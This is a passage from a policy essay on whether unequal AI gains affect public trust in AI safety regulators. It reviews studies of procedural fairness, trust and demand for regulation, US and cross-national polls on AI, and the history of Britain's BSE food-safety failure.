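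An effect of 0.24 is modest, and we can probably learn little from it about the effect of a handful of AI billionaires. The ratio measures the incomes of a fifth of the population, whereas the fortunes of Anthropic's founders are mostly shares, and paper gains on shares don't count as income. AI could therefore create enormous private wealth while barely changing the ratio. If AI replaced many workers' wages with profits, the ratio would be a better guide.

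The same analysis suggests why inequality lowers trust. When the ratio rose by one, people's belief that they had a say in politics fell by 0.26 points, and each one-point fall in that belief was associated with a 0.48-point fall in trust. Together, these account for a loss of about 0.125 points of trust, roughly half of the total effect. People on the left lost about twice as much trust overall as everyone else, as one would expect if they care more about equality. But the loss linked to feeling they had less of a say was about the same size in both groups, though for the left it was statistically significant only when the researchers left out Lithuania. People who don't object to billionaires may therefore still object to their having more influence over the government.

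If the loss of trust comes partly from feeling powerless, a regulator can address part of the cause by giving ordinary people more influence over its decisions. The evidence that feeling powerless lowers trust is weaker than the evidence for inequality's overall effect on trust, because people answered the questions about influence and trust in the same interview, and those who distrust politicians will naturally say that politicians ignore them. Researchers also disagree about how inequality lowers trust. Bienstman found that it works mainly through people's views of the economy, and partly through worries about status and lower trust in other people. In the study of 22 countries, status and trust in others explained almost nothing.

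Lobeck and Støstad (2023), in *The Consequences of Inequality*, think large-scale causal evidence is unlikely to appear because nobody can randomly assign inequality to countries. Researchers can, however, vary the information people receive about it. Lobeck and Støstad surveyed 6,731 Americans, 67% of whom thought that inequality damages trust in society. They showed some participants a video about wages, productivity and the income share of the top 1% since 1980, which made them more supportive of redistribution. People who saw it were also more likely to report anger than those who saw videos linking inequality to crime or distrust. This shows that learning that gains have gone to a few can change what people want from government. But the change was in support for redistribution, so someone angry about AI fortunes might only want higher taxes and still accept the safety regulator's decisions.

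### Fair procedures in bad economic times

If inequality does lower trust, a government might be able to protect itself by behaving fairly. A closely related study, *Procedural Fairness, the Economy, and Support for Political Authorities* (Magalhães and Aguiar-Conraria, 2019), looked at voters' tendency to reward governments when the economy does well and punish them when it does badly. It found that when people thought the political system was fair, their approval of the government depended less on how they thought the economy was doing. Economic performance also had less effect on election results where government was more impartial. Magalhães and Aguiar-Conraria (2017), in *Procedural fairness and economic voting*, had reported a similar pattern across twenty years of elections in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies.

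This is the cushioning pattern that appeared in the laboratory but not in the Swedish experiments on policy decisions. The election results are particularly useful because they rely on votes and growth rates rather than questionnaire answers. In surveys, a governing party's supporters may say that the economy is healthy and the system fair simply because they like the party. However, impartial governments also tend to run richer and more stable countries, where people may have savings or unemployment insurance to protect them in a recession. That could weaken the link between the economy and voting even if nobody cared about procedures.

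A survey that interviewed the same people three times about their dealings with the welfare state had similar results. Both the quality of the service and the chance to voice an opinion affected political trust, and the latter mattered especially to people who were dissatisfied with what they received. Being locked out of a chatbot by an automated age check is more like dealing with the welfare state than like a national election.

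*Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, by Magalhães and Abril, describes a Portuguese experiment in which procedure mattered more than the outcome. The 939 participants imagined that their mayor had to choose between restoring neglected historic buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility. Some participants read that the mayor had let citizens speak first, consulted independent experts or published the relevant documents in advance. Others read that the mayor had decided behind closed doors, consulted only party colleagues or released the documents only afterwards and on request.

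The table gives the total effects on satisfaction with the mayor's office, in standardised units.

| What varied | Effect of the fairer procedure | Effect of getting the preferred project |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens could speak | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Whom the mayor consulted | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| When the documents were public | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Esaiasson and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, even though Magalhães and Abril based their design on that earlier study. One reason may be that Magalhães and Abril asked what participants thought of the mayor, not whether they accepted the decision. A person can think well of an honest mayor and still dislike the project. The stakes also differed. Both projects were good for the town, so losing probably didn't hurt much, and some of the unfair procedures were plainly bad practice. Magalhães and Abril recruited participants through social networks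 and email, so the sample represents the Portuguese public poorly. Perceived fairness significantly reduced the effect of the outcome only in the test of transparency.

Taken with the Swedish results, this suggests that a fair process may improve an AI regulator's standing more than it improves acceptance of any one ruling. But none of these studies measured how economic gains were shared. Magalhães and Aguiar-Conraria studied whether the economy did well or badly, and an AI boom whose profits went mostly to a few owners could still count as good performance by their measure.

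### Why distrustful people want more regulation

In many countries, people who distrust their government nevertheless want more of it. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers the explanation that they may think officials are corrupt but businesses are worse.

In their model, some people are "civic", which roughly means honest, and the rest are not. Everyone can start a business and earn a profit between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A dishonest person's business also harms the rest of society, for example through pollution or shoddy goods, and the harm is always greater than the profit. Nobody can tell in advance who is honest.

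Society then votes on whether businesses should need permission to open. The officials who would grant it come from the same population, so they are no more honest than anyone else. An honest official turns everyone away because the businesses might do harm. A dishonest official lets in anyone who pays a bribe, which honest entrepreneurs refuse to do. The dishonest official earns the most by demanding a bribe of 0.5, since a higher one would drive away too many entrepreneurs and a lower one would bring in too little from each. So the only businesses that open belong to dishonest people who meet a dishonest official and expect to earn more than 0.5.

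This sounds like a terrible system, because it keeps out every honest entrepreneur. But it also keeps out many dishonest ones. Let α be the share of people who are honest and e the harm that each dishonest business does. Leaving out a very small bonus that the model gives honest entrepreneurs, the value of business to society is:

- without regulation: ½ − (1 − α)e
- with corrupt regulation: ½(1 − α)²(¾ − e)

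The table shows these for a harm of 1.5, a number chosen only for illustration. A complete ban on business would be worth 0 in every row.

| Share of honest people | No regulation | Corrupt regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35 | −0.004 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 10% | −0.85 | −0.30 |

Regulation is only a hindrance when 90% of people are honest. When 10% are honest, corrupt regulation prevents about two-thirds of the loss, so people are right to vote for it. They would want more of it, because a complete ban would be even better.

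Each situation tends to sustain itself. In the honest society there are no permits to sell, so people gain nothing by being dishonest. In the dishonest society, people can earn bribes as officials and buy their way into business as entrepreneurs, so parents have less reason to raise honest children.

Aghion and colleagues compared the model with survey data from up to 57 countries. Differences in how much people distrust each other accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. The link remained after they adjusted for income, education and population, but it didn't hold among poor countries alone. Attitudes also fit the model. About 92% of Russians wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries, where trust is higher. Within countries,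 people who distrusted others were more likely to think competition harmful and to want the government to take more responsibility. People who distrusted civil servants also disliked competition more, which is hard to explain if distrust of officials simply makes people want a smaller state.

The data don't prove that distrust causes the demand. People with insecure lives might both distrust others and want protection from the state, and controlling for income removes only part of that problem. The survey questions were also about wages, competition and the general role of government, not safety. Still, the reasoning applies easily to AI. Someone might suspect that an AI regulator is too close to the companies and still prefer it to leaving them alone. Carpenter and Moss would call such a regulator weakly captured, since the public is still better off with it.

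Demand for regulation therefore doesn't measure a regulator's legitimacy. If 80% of people say that AI needs stricter rules, some may trust the regulator, while others may only trust it more than they trust the industry. The second group hasn't agreed that the regulator has the right to decide, or that people ought to accept its decisions. In the model, the same dishonest people who vote for the rules then bribe their way around them. This helps explain why AI polls can find low trust alongside high demand for rules. A regulator that took such polls as a sign of goodwill might be unprepared for opposition to its first unpopular restriction on users.

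### Fairness, effectiveness and trust compared

Research on mining and climate policy is closer to the AI case because it covers both the division of gains or costs and other reasons for accepting an industry or a policy. Mining is a good comparison because a few companies often make large profits from a resource while people nearby put up with the dust and noise. Airong Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in Australia, China and Chile for a study published in 2015. In all three countries, people were more accepting of mining if they thought that its benefits were shared fairly, that decisions about it gave the public a fair hearing and that the government could hold mining companies to account. Trust in the industry explained much of this link.

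The results were broadly similar in two democracies and a one-party state. People seem to care about both distribution and procedure, so a fair hearing may not make up for a division they consider unfair. The finding about government also suggests that a strong regulator can help the industry it regulates. But Zhang and colleagues measured whether people accepted mining, which corresponds to accepting AI itself rather than accepting a regulator's decision to block an AI model.

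Climate taxes and laws are closer to safety restrictions, since they impose a burden now to prevent a larger harm later. A 2022 meta-analysis by Magnus Bergquist and colleagues combined 89 datasets from 33 countries to examine 15 possible influences on public support for them. The strongest predictors of support were whether people thought the policy was fair and whether they thought it would work. Trust was a weaker predictor, and characteristics such as age and sex mattered very little.

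If the same order holds for AI, a regulator would gain more from showing that a particular restriction is fair and prevents harm than from trying to improve its own general image. The pandemic surveys also found that people followed rules more when they thought the rules worked. However, judgments about a specific policy are bound to predict support for it better than general trust does, because they are almost the same opinion as support. A driver who hates a fuel tax will probably also call it unfair and useless, much as the losers in the Swedish experiments thought worse of the procedure. General trust doesn't overlap with support in this way, which may partly explain its smaller weight. Trust could also increase support indirectly, since someone who trusts the government is more likely to believe that its policy will work.

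"Fair" also had a narrower meaning in the climate studies than in the debate about AI gains. People judged how a tax or law would spread its own costs, not whether oil companies deserved their profits. Governments can change how those costs are spread through the policy's design, for instance with carbon rebates.

### What people expect from government

The latest large cross-country survey of trust is the OECD's, which covered 33 of its member countries in 2025. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low or no trust. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that only 31% thought people like them had a say in what the government does, and that those who thought so were much more likely to trust it.

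The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) includes several questions directly relevant to AI regulation. People answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the table gives the share who leaned towards the favourable answer.

| What people thought likely | Share |
|---|---|
| Government institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large emergency | 51% |
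| Government would regulate new technologies, such as AI, appropriately | 42% |
| Government would base a decision on the best available evidence | 42% |
| Government would change a policy that most people opposed | 39% |
| Government would refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that could harm society | 32% |
| A politician would refuse to do a favour in return for a well-paid private job | 32% |

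On the corporation's demand, 41% thought the government would give in, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Many people therefore expect something close to regulatory capture, even without any mention of a particular agency or AI company. The wording may exaggerate this slightly, because the survey asked how likely the government was to agree to the demand, so people who tend to answer "likely" to everything would have counted as cynics. But the question about the politician's job was phrased the other way round and produced the same 32%, so the wording probably doesn't explain much.

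The public has some grounds for its suspicion. OECD members meet only 43% of the OECD's criteria for good rules on lobbying, and 38% of its criteria for putting the rules into practice. Even so, the share of people who expect the government to refuse rose by three percentage points between 2023 and 2025.

More people expect the government to regulate new technology well (42%) than expect it to stand up to a corporation. The question about new technologies referred to helping "businesses and citizens use them responsibly", which sounds more like giving guidance than confronting a powerful company. But regulating AI well would sometimes mean refusing what AI companies want, so the 42% may overstate confidence in a regulator that has to block a profitable model.

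OECD researchers also compared otherwise similar people to estimate how their views relate to trust in national government. People who believed that the government uses good evidence were six percentage points more likely to trust it. The difference was 4.2 points for confidence that the government balances the interests of present and future generations, which is a kind of distributive fairness, and 3.1 points for expecting proper support in an economic crisis. These are correlations from a single round of interviews, with the same problems of cause and effect as before, but they suggest that people consider both how a government decides and whom its decisions benefit.

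An AI regulator may start out more trusted than the government that creates it, because people in most OECD countries trust the courts, police and civil service more than the national government. The United States, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, did not take part in the survey. Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* used an identical question there and found that 27% of Americans trusted the federal government, which would rank the country 31st of 39.

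## What polls and experiments show about AI and its regulators

Polls show fairly clearly that Americans doubt everyone will gain from AI, and that they want strict safety rules for it. They show much less about whether that doubt affects people's views on the rules, because pollsters usually ask about the gains and the rules separately and don't report how the answers are related. Most of the polls are American, although one large experiment covered seven countries.

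### Who people expect to gain

YouGov (2026) found in May that 64% of Americans thought it slightly or very unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, while 28% thought it somewhat likely and 8% very likely. Adults under 30 were the most hopeful, with 45% calling it somewhat or very likely.

Because the question asks about "everyone", a person who expects AI to make most people richer but put truck drivers out of work should answer "unlikely", and so should a person who expects no gains at all. The result therefore doesn't mean that 64% of Americans expect a few firms to take most of the gains.

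Many people worry more about their own livelihoods than about other people's wealth. In the same poll, 51% were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depend on, including 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 and 47% of those with more. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A safety regulator can't do much about job losses, though people may still blame the government that runs the regulator.

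News about AI companies' value may also affect how people answer. In June 2026, an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) described AI companies racing toward trillion-dollar valuations and covered a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would put a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest ones. Anthropic's founders became billionaires on the stock market only in November, after nearly all of the polls described here, so opinion may have hardened since.

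Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults what had made their financial situation better or worse, and 63% said AI companies had made no difference. Another 25% said AI companies had made it worse, and 12% said better. Most people's views about the gains from AI are therefore probably based on expectations or the news, and could change quickly in either direction.

The survey also asked which industries do more harm than good. For AI companies, 37% said more harm and 27% said more good. That is close to the result for oil and gas companies (40% and 25%) and much better than the one for social media companies (51% and 16%). Banks were rated more favorably, at 20% and 38%.

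### Sharing the money

Most Americans support sharing AI wealth when a pollster suggests it. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that nearly two-thirds think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Support was 75% among Democrats, 62% among Republicans and 57% among independents. The most popular method was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest adults tended to prefer public ownership stakes, investment funds and retraining. Just Capital's announcement does not give the sample size or the exact question, so the figures deserve some caution.

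Verasight did publish its wording. It asked about a proposal to make AI companies give half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". A random half of respondents read that the proposal came from Sanders, and 64% of them supported it. The other half read only that it came from "a Senator", and 69% of them supported it.

A five-point difference is on the edge of statistical significance in a survey of this size. Sanders's name seems to have mattered more to Republicans, though. Their support was 59% without the name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). It is still surprising that nearly half of Republicans would back a democratic socialist's plan to take half of an industry's stock.

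One reason may be that the question mentions no drawbacks, such as that pension funds own some of the stock or that investors might put their money elsewhere. A different format produced much lower numbers. For Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 people looked at a list of policies and ticked every one they would ask politicians to adopt. A tax on AI companies and data centers that paid a dividend to all Americans was the most popular choice, but only 39.9% ticked it, compared with 37.3% for free retraining and 36.3% for easier unemployment benefits. So although perhaps two-thirds of people would welcome a share of AI wealth, well under half would ask politicians for it.

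Pollsters also disagree about what the public wants. Blue Rose Research (2026) concludes that voters don't want the government to "hand out checks", while Just Capital found that cash was most people's first choice. Blue Rose also found that 79% of people worry that the government has no plan for displaced industries, but its summary uses rather loaded language, such as "tinderbox economy", and similar wording in the poll may have raised that figure.

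People who like the idea of sharing the wealth from AI may not trust anyone to do it. The Global Dialogues survey covered 1,041 people in 64 countries and was run in partnership with the Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on sharing the gains from AI. Respondents tended to distrust governments and to fear corruption in any fund that distributed AI wealth. Asked how members of a governing body should be chosen, 48% preferred selection for expertise, 34% election and only 11% appointment by governments. The sample doesn't represent the population of the world or of any one country.

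Governments appoint the leaders of most regulators, which was the least popular option. But what people prefer in the abstract may not affect how they react to a decision. In the Swedish experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, people's acceptance of a decision rarely depended on whether experts or elected representatives had made it.

### Low trust and high demand

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had little and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

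The words about slowing down are meant to remind people that safety has a drawback, but most respondents didn't see a slowdown as a drawback. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not to stop it. The 86% is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a safety rule that made them give up something they valued.

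Confidence in the government is not much higher than trust in the companies. Pew Research Center found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, cites a Fox News poll in which 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

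The same people want the government to do a lot about AI. About eight in ten told AP-NORC pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation.

Verasight found that 81% of Americans would let the federal government keep an AI system off the market "if it is found to pose a risk". If that poll and Pew's describe the same public, at least 81 + 67 − 100 = 48% of Americans, or roughly half, want the government to have this power but have little confidence in its ability to use it.

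One explanation, from Aghion and colleagues' model, is that people who distrust officials may distrust businesses even more. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) fits this explanation. Its June poll of 1,002 registered voters found that voters consider technology companies a greater threat to the country than the government.

Another, simpler explanation is that "little confidence" can mean someone expects the regulator to be too weak. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated with the president because she thought the government was going to let AI companies "do whatever they want". A person like her would presumably say she lacked confidence in the government's regulation of AI, and would think better of it if it blocked a dangerous model. Someone who expects the regulator to abuse its power would also report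 little confidence, but would think worse of it for blocking the model. None of these polls distinguishes between the two, although the difference matters a lot to a new agency deciding how tough to be.

### A real restriction in the polls

Verasight's June survey is especially useful because it began on 18 June 2026, six days after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while both models were still affected. The public knew little about the reasons for the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government had not published it. The table shows three of the survey's questions.

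| What Verasight asked | For the government | For the companies | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the federal government be able to block a system found to pose a risk? | 81% | 19% | Not offered |
| Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% | 15% | 35% |
| Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe, the government or Anthropic? | 30% | 14% | 56% |

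(In the first row, "for the companies" means opposing the power to block.)

Much of the apparent drop in support for the government as the questions become more concrete comes from people answering "not sure". Among people who chose a side, 77% chose the government on the question of who should have the final say, close to the 81% in the first row, and 68% chose it on the disputed model. The main difference between the general questions and the one about the disputed model is that over half of the public had no view on the latter.

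The question about the final say comes closest of any in these polls to measuring legitimacy, because it concerns who has the right to decide when the parties disagree. But in that question, an AI company is the one that has to accept the decision. Legitimacy, as defined earlier, also requires people to think that they themselves ought to accept decisions they dislike, and Verasight didn't ask about that.

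Most respondents had nothing to lose from the order either. Only 9% of those who had heard of at least one AI tool had used Claude in the previous 30 days, compared with 45% for ChatGPT and 46% for Google's Gemini. For the other 91%, the order only restricted a firm. If the government had switched off ChatGPT, many more people would have had an opinion, and the balance of opinion might have been different.

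People were also suspicious of the rules that AI companies propose for themselves. When Verasight asked about the motives behind these proposals, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% thought both motives counted equally. The first view is close to a belief in regulatory capture, and it suggests that a safety rule could lose support if the public comes to see it as the industry's own idea.

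Suspicion of AI companies hasn't yet turned people against regulation on a large scale. In the same survey, 89% wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release, even though some of the companies have called for rules themselves. Differences between age groups suggest there may be a small effect. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious of the companies' motives (53%, against 39% of those over 65) and somewhat less in favor of independent reviews (84%, against 94%). But they were also the most in favor of giving the government the final say, so suspicion clearly doesn't turn all of them against regulation.

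### When the government wanted fewer limits

The same two parties had a dispute earlier in the year with their positions reversed. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the military using its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

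This time more of the public sided with Anthropic than with the government. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from a think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, reports that 47% of 1,976 adults polled called penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% thought it necessary for national security. Respondents also opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, by 45% to 35%. Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 47% of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with the government.

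Anthropic was well ahead of the government in the polls in February and March, but well behind it in June. Each time, more people supported the side that wanted stricter limits on AI, and that side had changed by June. The company had probably not become much less trustworthy in those three months.

This is probably an effect of outcome favourability. If so, the June results are poor evidence that Americans regard the government as the rightful judge of AI safety. They may only have liked the idea of a restriction, a response Easton would call specific support.

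The polls also differ in subject and wording. Weapons and surveillance are moral issues for many people, whereas a method for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards is a technical one. The February question used the word "overreach", and the June question let people say they weren't familiar with the situation. Partisanship is a less convincing explanation. Republicans trusted the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9% in June, as expected under a Republican president. But according to Verasight, Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, even though the Trump administration had taken a very public position in the dispute.

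### Seven countries compared

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment on what people want from AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, which makes people choose between options, whereas ordinary polls let them say yes to everything. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they would strengthen technological innovation or people's safety against AI harms, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents picked the better proposal in each pair and rated both from 1 to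 7. The random variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

Safety had the largest effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were roughly 3 points each.

These figures understate how much each feature mattered, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so safety could not have influenced the choice. Without those pairs, the safety proposal won about 61% of the time (0.12 ÷ 0.57 = 0.21, a lead of roughly 61% to 39%). By the same calculation, a government proposal beat one from technology firms only about 53% of the time. This preference was slighter than the one for whichever proposal came first on the screen, which respondents chose 56% of the time. The random design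 stops that habit from biasing the results.

The table gives the results by country. The second column is average agreement, from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation.

| Country | Support for regulation | Aim | Who should develop the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety (not significant) | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
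| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety (weak) | No clear preference | International |

The public's preference for government authority therefore comes from four of the seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa may be more open to private rules because their states are less able to govern a complex technology. If so, their openness is reasonable. Because countries differ, an American or British poll can't be assumed to represent opinion worldwide. In China, people may also be reluctant to tell a survey company that they would rather the government stayed out of something.

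Across all seven countries, people preferred government to firms for AI used in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for AI used in the workplace. The workplace result is a little surprising, because many people expect to lose out there.

Trust in government didn't predict support for regulation. Allowing for age, income, perceived risk and other factors, people with high trust scored only 0.12 points higher than people with low trust. With the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.28, so the study rules out a large relationship but not a small one. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity.

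People who trusted their government had a stronger preference for putting government, rather than firms, in charge. Distrustful people wanted AI regulated about as much as everyone else but were less sure that the government should do it. This difference over who should be in charge came from one of several comparisons that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, so it needs confirming.

In another unplanned comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite of 1,632 people, with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite cared less about safety, by 8.5 points, and preferred government over technology firms more strongly, by 8.6 points, which is nearly three times the average preference for government in the whole sample. If people in between the two groups held views in between, the non-elite may have had almost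 no preference for government. The people least likely to own shares in an AI company therefore care most about safety, but a government regulator can't count on their support.

The survey has some ordinary weaknesses. Its participants came from online panels, which include too few people with little education, and almost 40% of them failed a rather strict test of whether they were reading the questions. The results were similar, or slightly clearer, among those who passed.

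A bigger limitation for this subject is that the experiment measured preferences about rules, not reactions to a regulator's decision. Participants lost nothing, and the proposals did not mention higher prices, delays or identity checks. They referred only to "government authorities", not to an independent agency. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with regulation that matches public preferences. The Swedish experiments give some support to this, since people accepted decisions much more readily when they got the outcome they wanted. But someone who generally prefers safety to innovation could still object when a safety rule locks them out of their account.

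### Views about the gains and views about the rules

In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, left-wing and right-wing people gave nearly the same support to AI regulation, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant. They placed people on the left or right using questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Richer people were more supportive than poorer ones, by about 0.6 points. This is only a partial test of whether anger about unequal gains drives the demand for regulation, but if it did, we would expect more support from poorer people and from those who care most about equality.

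The American polls show a similar pattern. The table compares Democrats' and Republicans' answers to five questions, the first from YouGov and the rest from Verasight.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very unlikely to benefit everyone economically | 48% | 31% | 17 |
| AI companies should transfer half their stock to a public fund (Sanders not named) | 82% | 59% | 23 |
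| Independent evaluators should review powerful systems before release | 91% | 87% | 4 |
| The government should be able to block risky systems | 83% | 80% | 3 |
| The government should have the final say in safety disputes | 53% | 52% | 1 |

The parties disagree about how the gains will be distributed and what to do about it, but they agree almost exactly about safety regulation. Americans seem to treat the two as separate issues. This is fairly good news for a regulator, because people who think the economy is rigged haven't so far concluded that safety rules help rig it.

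There are three reasons to doubt this conclusion. When more than 80% of people support a measure, there is little room for groups to differ. Democrats might also have been reluctant to give the Trump administration more power, which could have hidden a real link between their views on inequality and their support for regulation. Finally, all three safety questions in the table concern restrictions on firms. If resentment instead makes people reject restrictions on users, these polls would have missed that effect.

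Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries who had said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology best predicted a favourable answer. Views on redistribution and on the legitimacy of institutions also helped predict answers, but only among some kinds of people. When the researchers sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values, the share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2%, so no group was solidly for or against AI.

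Flanders and Nungsari also describe two ways in which trust could affect these attitudes. People may welcome AI because they trust their institutions to manage it, or because they distrust their institutions and hope that a machine will be less corrupt. Where people see AI as an escape from bad officials, a safety restriction could look like those officials protecting themselves. The World Values Survey has no direct question about this, so it can't show how common such a view is.

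### Experiments on AI and distribution

Correlations like these can't show what would happen if more people came to believe that a few firms were taking the gains. Researchers have to test that by changing what people believe. Baobao Zhang did something similar in three survey experiments with American workers, reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). Zhang told some of the workers about the effects of automation on jobs. This convinced them that automation threatened American workers, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

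By contrast, Lobeck and Støstad's video about the income share of the top 1% made Americans more supportive of redistribution. A story about who got rich may change opinions more easily than a warning about automation. Zhang also ran the experiments before ChatGPT's release, when automation probably seemed a more distant threat. Both studies measured support for economic policies, not for safety regulation.

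Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues came closer in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They found that the benefit people saw in AI predicted their attitudes to its use but not to its governance. For example, someone who thinks a medical AI system is very useful is keener to see hospitals adopt it, but no less willing to have it regulated. This again suggests that people judge AI's use and its regulation separately. But believing that AI is beneficial is different from having a view about who gets the benefits, and the study also found that egalitarian values helped to shape attitudes to AI. That finding doesn't fit perfectly with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that left and right hardly differ, perhaps because a left-right scale is a crude measure of how much people care about equality.

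None of the polls and experiments described here varied who gains from AI and then measured whether people accepted a regulator's decision. Any answer to the central question therefore still depends on evidence from outside AI and on hints from polls designed for other purposes.

A pollster could fill much of this gap cheaply by running the experiment suggested earlier, which varies what people hear about who will gain. Verasight used the same method when it randomly changed one detail in its question about AI stock. With about 850 people in each group, as in that survey, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of six or seven points. To be useful, it would have to describe a model that respondents use.

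## How regulators of food, nuclear power, aircraft and embryo research kept or lost trust

An experiment can show how people react to one decision. Histories of regulators cover decades of decisions, but they give much weaker evidence about why people trusted or distrusted them. People who design new regulators often cite Britain's Food Standards Agency and Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority as successes, and the US Atomic Energy Commission and Federal Aviation Administration as warnings. In all four fields, critics complained that the people making safety decisions were too close to the people who gained from those decisions.

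### What a case history can show

One case can prove that something is possible, for example that the public can trust a new agency after distrusting the ministry it replaced. A case can also disprove a general claim, such as that separating a regulator from an industry's promoters always restores trust. But it can rarely show how much any one reform achieved, because governments tend to change an agency's powers, leaders and name at once.

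Choosing only successes is another problem. If a researcher found that five trusted regulators all meet in public, that would say little about whether public meetings build trust unless the researcher also knew how many distrusted regulators do the same. At least one very controversial regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, does so because the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires it to open its commissioners' meetings, with some exceptions.

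A rise in trust after a regulator is reformed is weak evidence that the reform worked. Governments usually reform a regulator after a scandal, when trust is unusually low, and some of the lost trust would probably return anyway as people forgot the scandal.

For each case, it helps to ask why the regulator looked too close to industry, what the government changed, what anyone measured before and after, and what else could explain the difference.

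### Food after mad cow disease

In the 1980s British cattle began to die of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), which became an epidemic because farmers gave cattle feed containing animal protein. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to both support farming and keep food safe. For years the government reassured people about beef, but on 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. By the time the BSE Inquiry published its *Findings and Conclusions* in 2000, over 80 people had died of it or seemed to be dying, most of them young.

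The ministry's two duties made it easy for people to suspect its motives. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, blamed unresolved conflicts of interest in the ministry and "a pervasive culture of secrecy". In a 1997 report quoted in Marketing Week's *A Grubby Business*, the nutrition expert Philip James complained that people thought political and industrial interests determined food safety decisions.

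The BSE Inquiry concluded that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, and that the government had not lied. Officials sincerely believed that the risk to humans was remote, but they didn't tell the public about it because they feared causing panic, and the public felt betrayed. An AI agency could make the same mistake in good faith. If its staff think a model is very unlikely to cause a disaster but say only that it is safe, people may later conclude that the agency was protecting the developer.

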